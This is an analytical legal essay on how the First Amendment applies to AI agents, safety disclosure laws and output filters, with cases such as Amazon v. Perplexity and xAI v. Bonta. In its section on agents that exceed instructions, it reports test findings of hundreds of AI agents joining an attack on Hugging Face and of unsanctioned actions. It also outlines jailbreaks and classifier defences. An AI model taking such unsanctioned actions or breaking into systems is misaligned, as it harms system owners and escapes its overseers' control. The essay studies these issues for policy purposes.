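However, an agent's output shouldn't count as conduct just because software executes it. Software also runs a command when an agent publishes an essay, but any harm comes from people reading the essay.

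### The agent as a user's tool

Civil-liberties groups object that limiting an agent also limits the person who uses it to speak or gather information. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute made this argument in a friend-of-the-court brief for Perplexity, an AI company that Amazon had sued over a shopping agent. According to MediaPost's *Watchdogs To Court*, they wrote that the agent resembles automated tools on which "much public interest journalism and research rely". The digital-rights group EFF gave the example of researchers who create test accounts to study how a service displays housing offers.

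Courts have recognised that laws restricting online access can raise First Amendment problems. In *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), a federal judge let researchers pursue a First Amendment challenge to an anti-hacking law that they feared would criminalise their tests for online discrimination. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred registered sex offenders from social media. The Court held that even if the law was content-neutral, it failed intermediate scrutiny because it cut people off from too much lawful speech. A law that kept AI agents off the whole web would face the same objection, although users could still browse for themselves.

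The publishers' trade group, News/Media Alliance (2026), disagreed in the same case. It argued that a bot that misidentifies itself to get past access controls has no authorisation, and that holding its maker liable would not violate the First Amendment. The group says its members need paywalls and account registration to fund journalism, so both sides claim to be protecting the press.

The civil-liberties groups have a good argument against broad limits on automated reading, but it is much weaker against a ban on breaking into private systems. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court observed that a reporter who steals documents can be prosecuted however newsworthy they are. The law should not treat theft by a reporter's AI agent more leniently.

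### Five acts by one agent

Suppose a tenants' campaigner gives an agent five tasks as part of a campaign against a large landlord.

| Act | Sorting | Test a court would probably use |
|---|---|---|
| Write an essay attacking the landlord | Expression | Strict scrutiny for a rule based on content |
| Post the essay under a false identity | Mostly expression, unless the lie is a fraud | Strict scrutiny for a ban on political posts; rational-basis review for a fraud law |
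| Scrape rents from a public website | Mixed | Intermediate scrutiny for a general limit; strict scrutiny if the limit depends on the topic |
| Order 5,000 leaflets | Conduct | Rational-basis review |
| Enter the landlord's private database without permission | Conduct | Rational-basis review |

The essay raises the question of whether AI-generated text is protected, but the campaigner has her own right to publish it. The agent's order is simpler because, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the deal. A spending limit on agents would regulate that transaction, whereas a ban on agents buying political leaflets would regulate the message, even though the act is still a purchase.

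A false identity is harder to classify because the lie may be harmless. The First Amendment protects anonymous leaflets, and a pen name serves a similar purpose. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals, and the justices in the majority distinguished such lies from fraud. The state could punish the deception if the agent posed as a real tenant to collect donations. A legislature would find it much harder to write a valid ban on posting under 500 invented names to make the campaign look popular, because that might not cost anyone money.

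Scraping, the automated copying of information from websites, is the hardest of the five because it uses someone else's servers, but its purpose is to learn something. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit concluded that copying public profiles probably did not violate federal anti-hacking law, because anyone could view them without a password. LinkedIn later won a ruling that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

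Scrapers can also face other claims. In December 2026, Koenig reported in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* that a New York federal judge had largely refused to dismiss Reddit's suit against Oxylabs, a Lithuanian company. The judge saw no reason to excuse a scraper simply because it also offers its services for legitimate purposes.

A legislature can limit how many requests per minute an agent sends to a website, because an overloaded server fails regardless of what the agent is reading. It should not ban agents from collecting data on rents while allowing them to collect weather reports. But a content-neutral limit would slow a tenants' campaigner who is collecting rent data as much as a company copying the whole site, and it would not stop a patient attacker from gathering dangerous information.

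### Who enters a website when an agent does?

The main federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Courts treat the entry as the offence, even though typing a stolen password is a way of writing something. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court described authorisation as a gate that is either up or down, so a person who may open a file does not violate the Act by opening it for a bad reason.

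Amazon's suit against Perplexity forced courts to decide who is accessing a website when an AI agent logs in. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its agents were not welcome. In a cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity was using agents to log in to customers' accounts without telling Amazon.

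In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" of a violation. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had collected, according to Mondaq. The Ninth Circuit put her order on hold, then vacated it on 4 August.

Writing for the panel, Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity had not. He gave three main reasons:

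- The Act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or company, and the assistant is only a tool.
- Under *Van Buren*, access means entering a computer system. Perplexity's servers exchanged data with the user's computer but never communicated directly with Amazon's.
- The Act is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve real ambiguity against liability. Amazon's reading might also have made ordinary shoppers accomplices to a crime.

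Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for causing messages to appear on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Smith answered that the earlier panel had assumed there was access and mostly discussed authorisation.

The distinction is thin, because Perplexity's servers sent the assistant instructions for navigating the site. A company that moved the browser onto its own servers would do nearly the same thing for the customer but have a much weaker defence. Smith acknowledged that different facts might show that Perplexity controlled the assistant enough to be entering Amazon's servers itself. He also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort.

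The Ninth Circuit interpreted a statute and did not decide whether an agent's browsing is speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* called the decision a win for user control, independent journalism and research. Congress could override the decision by amending the statute, and only then might a court have to decide the constitutional question.

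Amazon claimed that the assistant created security risks, but only one of its expert's examples involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon. The panel called the evidence limited. A legislature that wants to restrict agents on security grounds should collect better evidence than Amazon offered before it acts.

### From hacking law to contracts

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MLex (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

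Amazon then relied more on its contracts. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the company began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a popup saying that unauthorised agents violate terms its customers have accepted. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see users' passwords or payment methods.

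The Ninth Circuit noted that its decision did not stop Amazon from controlling access through its terms of service. The First Amendment does not stop it either, because Amazon is a private company. But those terms most clearly bind the customers who accepted them, and a retailer may not want to sue its customers.

Amazon also filed an amended complaint in September, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. At a November hearing, the judge indicated that a claim about Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*).

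In the latest ruling, which became public on 1 December 2026, the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon pursue its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Amazon still has to prove those claims. If the evidence shows that Perplexity's own servers access Amazon's site when customers use those devices, the reasoning that protected Perplexity in August will not help it much.

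### Agents that exceed their instructions

Frontier safety rules are more concerned with agents that take dangerous steps nobody requested than with agents that do what their users asked, such as shopping agents. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face and found that some 700 of about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test had joined in. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. That figure comes from test conditions and does not measure the rate among ordinary users.

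The break-in at Hugging Face was conduct, and would have been even if it had carried a political or artistic message. The agents also exchanged messages, which look more like speech, but a rule that isolated agents from each other during tests would regulate how a company runs its machines and would not stop any person from speaking or reading. The institute's label of "unsanctioned" doesn't settle whether an action is conduct or expression. An agent might delete a file without permission, which a regulator can treat as conduct, or publish an opinion its operator didn't want, which a state could not punish without restricting expression.

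Anti-hacking law covers break-ins by AI agents poorly. The relevant provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies only if a person intentionally accesses a computer, and the Ninth Circuit has said that an agent is not a person. If nobody at a company intended a break-in, prosecutors may have no one to charge under that provision. Victims can still sue for negligence, but a legislature that wants to prevent break-ins needs to impose a duty on whoever runs the agent.

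### Limits on what an agent may enter

A legislature could impose that duty on the operator, meaning the person or company that runs the agent:

> An operator shall take reasonable measures to prevent an AI agent from entering a password-protected computer system unless the system's owner, or a person entitled to use the account, has permitted the entry.

The operator can comply by programming the surrounding software to reject forbidden commands, without changing what the model writes. This is good evidence that the rule regulates conduct, and a court would probably apply rational-basis review. The rule also leaves developers free to publish open-weight models, because it applies to whoever connects a model to tools.

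The words "or a person entitled to use the account" let users authorise an agent without the website owner's permission, which resolves the policy question in *Amazon v. Perplexity* in their favour. If the statute always required the owner's permission, a website could use the state's power to shut out a researcher's agent or a rival's shopping assistant. This choice does fairly little harm to frontier safety, because the break-ins that matter most involve systems that neither the owner nor any account holder opened to the agent.

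The rule would not stop an agent with valid login details from destroying the files it was supposed to organise. A legislature could require a person to confirm large payments and mass deletions, though this would make agents slower and less useful. The legislature should not require confirmation before an agent publishes criticism of a politician.

### Identifying agents

A browser normally sends each website a user-agent string, a short line of text that names the software making the request. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block its assistant.

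A law requiring AI agents to disclose that they are automated would compel speech, but the disclosure would be a plain fact about a product. A court would probably apply the lenient test for factual commercial disclosures when an agent is buying something. Requiring the agent to name its user as well would be much riskier legally, because it would burden anonymous reading just as identity checks on chatbot users would.

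California has had a narrower identification law since 2019. It forbids using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity to encourage a sale or influence a vote. The sales provision resembles ordinary consumer protection and is fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge. The provision on votes covers political speech, so a challenger could ask a court to apply strict scrutiny.

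Identification also lets website owners discriminate among agents. A housing platform could show honest prices to a researcher's agent and different ones to everyone else. Drafters can reduce this problem by requiring identification only when an agent logs in to an account, makes a purchase or offers something for sale. Agents that only read public pages would then remain unidentified, including any looking for weaknesses to attack. Criminals would ignore the requirement anyway, so identification helps mainly with accidents caused by law-abiding operators.

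### Logging actions

An action log records which commands an agent ran, when it ran them and what happened. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and the organisations that use them will generally have to keep the logs for at least six months.

A US law requiring logs of AI agents' payments, logins and changes to files would probably face rational-basis review. As with chatbot logs, though, a full record would contain users' private words, such as their searches and emails. The law should therefore require a record that an agent sent a message, but not of the message's contents.

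Investigators lose important evidence under that rule. To understand why hundreds of agents joined an attack, METR had to study their reasoning and communications as well as their actions. A legislature could require full logs for a developer's internal tests, where the company sets the tasks and customers usually aren't sharing private information, and shorter logs for agents that the public uses. Investigators would then know less about those public agents.

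### A duty to build agents that obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes that developers design agents to comply with a broad set of laws, even when a user tells them not to. It also suggests giving agents legal duties without treating them as people with rights. This could fill the gap left by statutes that apply to "whoever" commits an act, because a statute could prohibit conduct by an agent without requiring that a human intended it.

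A general duty to obey "all applicable law" would cause free-speech problems, since many laws concern what people say. For fear of defamation, a cautious developer might train its agent to refuse to write harsh criticism of any business, even if it was true. The agent might also obey a local ban on protest that a court would have struck down. A challenger could then argue that the duty filters the agent's output on every subject, and *Chiles* would make it hard for the government to reply that an agent's words are merely conduct.

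A safer duty would list particular offences, such as unauthorised computer access, theft and the destruction of property. It should also define the forbidden acts without reference to what the agent knew or wanted, since nobody can reliably prove an agent's intent. The government could test compliance by giving an agent a task that it can finish faster by breaking into a simulated system, then checking whether it does. A developer could pass that test and still sell an agent that tells criminals how to break into systems, because the duty would cover the agent's actions but not its advice.

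## Requiring public disclosure of safety plans and training data

A law that requires a company to tell the public about its product compels speech, even when the required statement is true and mundane. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) quotes a 1995 Supreme Court decision that protects a speaker from having to make unwelcome "statements of fact" as well as statements of opinion. Legislators often treat transparency as the mild option because a disclosure law still lets a company build and sell what it likes.

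Disclosure duties have also reached court sooner than harsher measures. One reason is that states have passed disclosure laws, while bans on releasing models have mostly stayed in draft. Another is that a company cannot take back a secret once it has published it, so it has good reason to sue before the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI sued California three days before the state's training data law took effect.

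Some critics object that disclosure laws are too easy to pass. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, calls disclosure "the feckless legislator's favorite tool" because the government designs a form and others bear the cost of filling it in.

### Commercial speech and its two tests

In the Ninth Circuit, a public disclosure requirement faces strict scrutiny unless the required statement counts as commercial speech. The core of that category is speech that only proposes a sale, such as an advertisement. In *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), the court extended the category to reports on price increases that Oregon requires from drug companies, because the reports give buyers economic information about a particular product.

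Courts judge commercial speech by one of two tests. The stricter one comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980). New York had banned electric utilities from running advertisements that promoted electricity use. The Supreme Court accepted that saving energy was a substantial interest, but struck down the ban because it also covered advertisements for efficient appliances.

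The easier test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. Ohio disciplined him for not disclosing that they might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court upheld the disclosure requirement. It reasoned that an advertiser has little constitutionally protected interest in withholding factual information about his own services.

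| | *Central Hudson* | *Zauderer* |
|---|---|---|
| Speech covered | Commercial speech that is lawful and not misleading | Required statements in commercial speech that are purely factual and uncontroversial |
| Government's interest | Substantial | Substantial, which the Ninth Circuit reads as "more than trivial" |
| Link between rule and interest | The rule directly advances the interest | The rule is reasonably related to the interest |
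| Limit on the burden | No more extensive than necessary | Not unjustified or unduly burdensome |

Suppose a state requires chatbot companies to publish whether they trained on medical records. Under *Zauderer*, the state needs a sensible reason to think patients would want to know. Under *Central Hudson*, it should expect to argue that the information is useful and explain why a shorter statement would not be enough.

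*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes a dispute over when the *Zauderer* test applies. The Ninth Circuit held in 2019 that a state may rely on the test for purposes other than preventing deception, and several other appeals courts agree. xAI and some judges would limit it to disclosures that correct misleading advertisements. That remains a minority view, but if the Supreme Court adopted it, most requirements to disclose facts about AI models would have to pass a harder test.

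### How courts narrowed the easier test

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about notices California required in crisis pregnancy clinics, the Supreme Court treated the word "uncontroversial" as a limit on when *Zauderer* applies. It refused to apply *Zauderer* to the notice about state-funded care, partly because the notice did not concern the clinics' own services and partly because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

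A second notice required unlicensed clinics to say they had no licence. The Court assumed that *Zauderer* might apply but found the burden too heavy. A billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed 29 more words from the government, in as many as 13 languages. The Court added that it was not questioning long-accepted health warnings or purely factual disclosures about commercial products.

Lower courts then had to decide whether a scientific dispute counts as a controversy. The Ninth Circuit upheld a Berkeley notice about radiation from mobile phones in 2019. As Sokhansanj and Arnold recount, later panels rejected cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, and for the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts disagree at least as much about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. A law requiring a chatbot to carry the label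 "this system may endanger humanity" would therefore probably fail, but a court might accept a notice that the company had not tested whether the model could help with weapons.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) matters more for safety plans. California's AB 587 required social media companies to report how they moderated categories of content the state had chosen, including hate speech and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit thought a company's existing terms of service might be commercial speech. But it held that the reports went further, because a company had to describe its practices in the state's categories and so reveal its opinions about its policies and its reasons for them. The court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement.

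### What AB 2013 requires

AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of its training data. It covers systems released since 1 January 2022, including free ones. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the law has no company-size threshold and no general exemption for open-weight models, so it applies to far more developers than a frontier safety law would.

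The summary must address 12 topics. Most call for plain facts, such as where the data came from, roughly how many data points it contains, whether the developer bought or licensed it, whether it includes personal information or copyrighted material, and when the developer collected it. Two topics also cover purposes, namely how the datasets further the system's intended purpose and why the developer cleaned or modified them.

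California's AB2013 exempts certain security, aircraft and national defence systems. It sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law. Sokhansanj (2026) observed in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted summaries without suing, and that OpenAI's was especially general. Popular AI also describes a summary from xAI that names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material.

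### xAI's complaint and the first ruling

xAI filed its complaint in federal court on 29 December 2025 and asked for a preliminary injunction in January. It made three constitutional claims:

- Under the First Amendment, California was compelling it to speak, and doing so on the basis of content and viewpoint.
- Under the Fifth Amendment, forced publication would destroy its trade secrets without compensation.
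- Under the Fourteenth Amendment, the law was too vague to follow.

Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between competing models, according to extracts from his order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). A doctor, for instance, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data.

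xAI argued that California's real target was bias. It quoted a passage about "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases" from the bill's legislative history. Bernal replied that the words came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, and not from a legislator or the statute. Nothing in the text, he wrote, suggested that the state wanted to influence what xAI's models say. A sponsor's own remark would have been harder to dismiss.

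Bernal was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial. He nevertheless applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He held that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. In his view, it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries.

The vagueness claim also failed at this stage. xAI argued that the law did not define "dataset", but Bernal pointed out that xAI had used the word without difficulty throughout its complaint. He also faulted the company's trade secret argument for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

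Despite California's victory, Bernal warned that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" under *Central Hudson*. Later evidence might show that general summaries do little for consumers, or that California asked for more than it needed. A legislature drafting a similar law should therefore collect evidence of who will use each disclosed item and how, because consumers' curiosity alone is generally not a substantial interest.

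### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. It made its broadest argument in the March brief, which it filed in support of the drug companies' petition asking the Supreme Court to review *Stolfi*. xAI contends that the tests for commercial speech make sense only when a company is already advertising or selling. If it is silent, there is no commercial speech to regulate, and a law that makes it talk should face strict scrutiny.

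xAI also argues that the Ninth Circuit's approach has no limit. Shoppers would like to know why Rolex charges what it does, or whether a carmaker privately thinks a rival's car is better. If the state's goal is to inform consumers, forcing a company to inform them will always advance that goal, so every such law would pass intermediate scrutiny. This is xAI's best point, but a state can answer it by naming a purpose beyond transparency, such as protecting people's privacy, and requiring disclosure only on topics that serve that purpose.

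California calls the summaries required by AB 2013 "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares them to ingredient labels. It notes that xAI's own lawyers compared training data to ingredients when they argued that the data was a trade secret. It answers the objection that a company may prefer to stay silent by pointing out that a food company would also rather not print how much saturated fat its product contains, which is exactly why the law requires the label. xAI also writes the summary in its own words and may add any explanation it likes.

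The comparison works well for most of the 12 topics, but less well for the questions about purpose. A developer that removed racist posts, or posts it considered misinformation, would have to explain a choice that many people see as political, although the nonprofit says that nobody disputes why developers clean data. Under *X Corp.*, a company's reasons also get stronger protection than its policies. California could delete the purpose questions and still require developers to tell consumers what they removed, but not why.

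The Knight First Amendment Institute supports California in *xAI v. Bonta*. Its brief argues that courts should apply relaxed review to laws that promote the flow of accurate information about commercial products, provided that the laws do not unduly burden the company's speech. On this view, disclosure serves free speech because it lets the public discuss information about AI models that a few companies would otherwise control. The argument depends on the disclosures being accurate facts, so it gives much less support to a law that makes companies publish opinions.

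The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent decisions on drug prices and climate disclosures. Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, the question xAI had pressed in its brief. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and developers must keep posting summaries in the meantime.

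The appeal concerns only temporary relief, but the court's choice of test could affect many other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for xAI would threaten the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thought the chance of xAI winning was "probably pretty low".

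The Supreme Court could also change the rules. In June 2026 it asked the federal government for its views on the Oregon case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. One question in the petition is whether correcting an "information asymmetry" about a product is enough to satisfy intermediate scrutiny. If the Court took the case and ruled that it is not, Bernal's reasoning would lose much of its support, whatever the Ninth Circuit decides about xAI.

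### A closer precedent from climate law

Nine days before the xAI argument, the Ninth Circuit decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (2026), on two California climate laws. It may be a better guide to safety plans than the training-data case, because it dealt with both measurements and predictions of risk. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* describes how the court divided the duties:

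- Companies must report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The majority treated these figures as commercial speech, because they are facts that investors can use, and found that the duty passed intermediate scrutiny.
- A duty to report emissions by suppliers and customers probably fails. The majority thought that these were too remote from the company's own business to be commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny.
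- A duty to publish reports on climate-related financial risk probably fails too, because it calls for predictive and subjective judgements about risk and strategy.

The vote was 2–1. Judge Bennett would have blocked the first duty as well, reasoning that company-wide emissions figures do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful.

The first holding helps defend AI safety laws against the argument that test results on weapons have nothing to do with a sale. A developer could make that argument because people rarely choose a chatbot based on how well it could help someone else build a weapon, and the people in danger may never use it. Greenhouse gases also harm people who never deal with the company that emits them, and the court accepted that investors' interest in the emissions figures was enough. Investors would care at least as much about a model that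 might expose its developer to enormous lawsuits.

The other holdings suggest that some AI disclosure duties could be vulnerable to legal challenge. A duty to publish how outsiders use a company's open-weight model would resemble the duty to report other companies' emissions, and a duty to forecast catastrophes would resemble the duty to report financial risks.

### Safety frameworks in three states

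California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, choose safeguards and respond to incidents. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe the requirements in New York's RAISE Act as similar. Illinois's SB 315 also relies on published frameworks and adds annual audits.

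The table sorts the main publication duties in SB 53.

| What the developer must publish | Fact or judgement? | Test a court would probably use |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, supported languages and intended uses | Fact | *Zauderer*, or *Central Hudson* at worst |
| The safety framework | Mostly a description of company policy | *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* |
| Whether outside evaluators took part | Fact | *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* |
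| Summary of risk assessments and results | Mixed | *Central Hudson* for test results; possibly strict scrutiny for conclusions about risk |
| Justification for a material change to the framework | Judgement | Possibly strict scrutiny |

The framework SB 53 requires resembles the terms of service that the court in *X Corp.* treated more leniently, since each company sets its own thresholds. A challenger would reply that the statute forces a company without a framework to write one and to organise it around the state's idea of catastrophic risk. California's best answer is that having a plan and following it are conduct, and that publication only tells people what the plan is. SB 53 also defines catastrophe by deaths, injuries and property damage, not by ideas the state dislikes.

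A requirement to publish a justification is harder to defend because it makes the developer state its reason for a policy. Illinois has the same requirement. Either state could instead require a developer to publish the old and new versions side by side, with the date of the change and the job title of whoever approved it. Readers could then see that the company had weakened a promise, but would have to work out the reason themselves.

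The state's interest in preventing mass casualties is much stronger than its interest in helping consumers choose products. But under *Central Hudson*, the state must also explain how publication reduces the danger. It could argue that outside researchers find mistakes in published tests, and that business customers avoid careless developers. Both claims are plausible, but a bill's sponsors should gather examples before a court asks for them.

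Trade secrets are less of a problem for SB 53 than for AB 2013, because SB 53 lets developers redact them, along with details that would endanger public safety or cybersecurity. Publishing a framework also does not seem to be an unusual burden. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites one from xAI dated 30 December 2025, the day after xAI sued over AB 2013.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A court would probably uphold that rule for the required reports. The rule would be easier to challenge if the state used it against a chief executive's newspaper article on the future of AI, because the article is part of a public debate. Limiting the ban to required documents and statements to customers or investors would avoid that dispute, but executives could then mislead the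 public elsewhere without breaking this law.

### Turning a judgement into facts

"We ran this test on 3 March, and the model answered 41 of 100 questions correctly" is a fact that someone could check. "This model poses a catastrophic risk" is a prediction, and two careful experts could disagree about it after reading the same results. A bill that wants the second kind of statement might say:

> Before releasing a covered model, a developer shall publish an assessment of whether the model poses a catastrophic risk and explain why its safeguards are adequate.

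A developer could compare this clause to the climate-risk reports, and a court might well apply strict scrutiny. The legislature could ask for much of the evidence without asking for the conclusion:

> Before releasing a covered model, a developer shall publish a list of the tests it ran for assistance with biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. For each test, it shall state the date, the model version, the result, and any threshold at which its own safety framework requires further safeguards. If it ran no test in one of these areas, it shall say so.

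Courts would probably apply intermediate scrutiny or a more lenient standard to this version, because the developer reports what it did to its own product and measures the result against its own plan. A statement that it ran no test is factual, even if it may embarrass the developer.

As with factual reports to a regulator, readers don't learn what the developer thinks a score means or what worries it has that no test measures. A company that chose easy tests could also publish a reassuring list of results without saying anything false. If it signed a conclusion, critics could at least hold it to that conclusion later.

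A state can still get some of this information by specifying which tests developers must run, since running a test is conduct and the score is a fact. Officials would have to keep replacing the tests as models improved. Requiring developers' opinions in a confidential report would not avoid the constitutional problem under *NetChoice*.

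## Rules on what a model may say

An output-filtering mandate addresses misuse more directly than a disclosure law because it regulates the model's answers, but it is much easier to attack as censorship. Minnesota has passed such a mandate against fake nude images, and a federal appeals court has put it on hold.

### How a filter works

Developers have two main ways to make a model withhold an answer, and many use both. In refusal training, they show the model dangerous requests paired with refusals, then reward it for declining similar ones. This changes the model's weights, so anyone who has a copy of the weights can often undo it with a little more training.

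A classifier is a separate model that reads the user's prompt, the answer or both and scores how likely the text is to break a rule. If the score is too high, the software blocks the answer. A developer can update a classifier without retraining the main model, but the classifier has no effect on copies of that model that run without it.

Users look for jailbreaks, prompts that get around these defences, for example by asking the model to play a criminal. Anthropic reported in 2025 that, in one test, classifiers cut the success rate of machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more innocent questions.

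Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day, and in 100 of them the user seeks help with a biological weapon. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest would stop 95 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones. Most of the people wrongly blocked would probably be students, nurses and others with ordinary questions about biology.

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, the law professor Peter Salib argues that regulators should have a safety margin. He says the law might have to respond when a model explains how to make tear gas or rat poison, because users may then be able to trick it into explaining how to make a nerve agent. This makes sense as engineering, but it is hard to reconcile with strict scrutiny, since the state would be suppressing less dangerous information to keep people from more dangerous information.

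Like the pathogen refusal rule, a filtering mandate is content-based on its face, because it has to name the forbidden subject. If a model's answers are protected speech, courts normally apply strict scrutiny to such a mandate.

### Minnesota's ban on fake nudes

Minnesota's law bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users create a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part not visible in the original photo, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit*. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000. xAI, which makes the image generator Grok Imagine, sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It called the law an overbroad, content-based ban.

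On 4 September, a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On 2 October, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, suspended the law during the appeal. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reported that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Neither ruling therefore helps settle whether AI-generated images are speech.

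The law had passed with only one vote against it. But even Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), which is unsympathetic to Musk and to "nudify" apps, argues that it was not narrowly tailored. A legislature that bans help with biological weapons should expect that a developer may bring a similar suit.

### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

An AI system has no constitutional rights of its own under current law, so any protection for its answers has to come from the rights of people or companies.

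In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) argue mainly from the rights of the people who read a chatbot's answers. They note that Americans may read foreign propaganda and books by dead authors such as Aristotle, even if the foreign governments and dead authors have no First Amendment rights. If a state barred chatbots from criticising the government, readers would lose arguments they might find persuasive, regardless of who or what wrote them.

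This argument is strong where politics is concerned, but courts have not settled how far it goes. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, calls it an unanswered question whether the Constitution protects people who want to read something from AI. Listeners lost in *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), when American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist in person. The Supreme Court let the government keep him out because it gave a reason that was legitimate on its face. That case involved immigration, where the government has unusually broad power, so it is a weak precedent for regulating chatbots.

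Volokh and his co-authors also argue that people speak through AI. Several appeals courts protect the right to film police in public, although filming alone communicates nothing, because the person filming can show the recording to others. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft a speech has a similar claim to protection. A novelist or a vaccine researcher who asks for a laboratory protocol might have one too, but someone who wants to follow the protocol at home does not.

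Salib rejects the view that a model's answers are anyone's protected speech. Developers build models that can express almost anything, and they cannot predict most answers. Users ask questions to get something they have not already thought of. He compares a developer to a parent, whose child's words are not the parent's own. He would still give answers some protection, because people have an interest in hearing them and in using AI as a tool for their own speech. Courts would then apply intermediate scrutiny or a weaker standard to rules on what a model may say.

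The comparison with a parent is less convincing when a developer deliberately steers a model's answers. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) recalls that Google's image generator briefly produced images of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in 2024. Critics blamed Google for the slant, and Google changed the system. The episode shows that Google had control over the model's general tendencies, though not over each answer.

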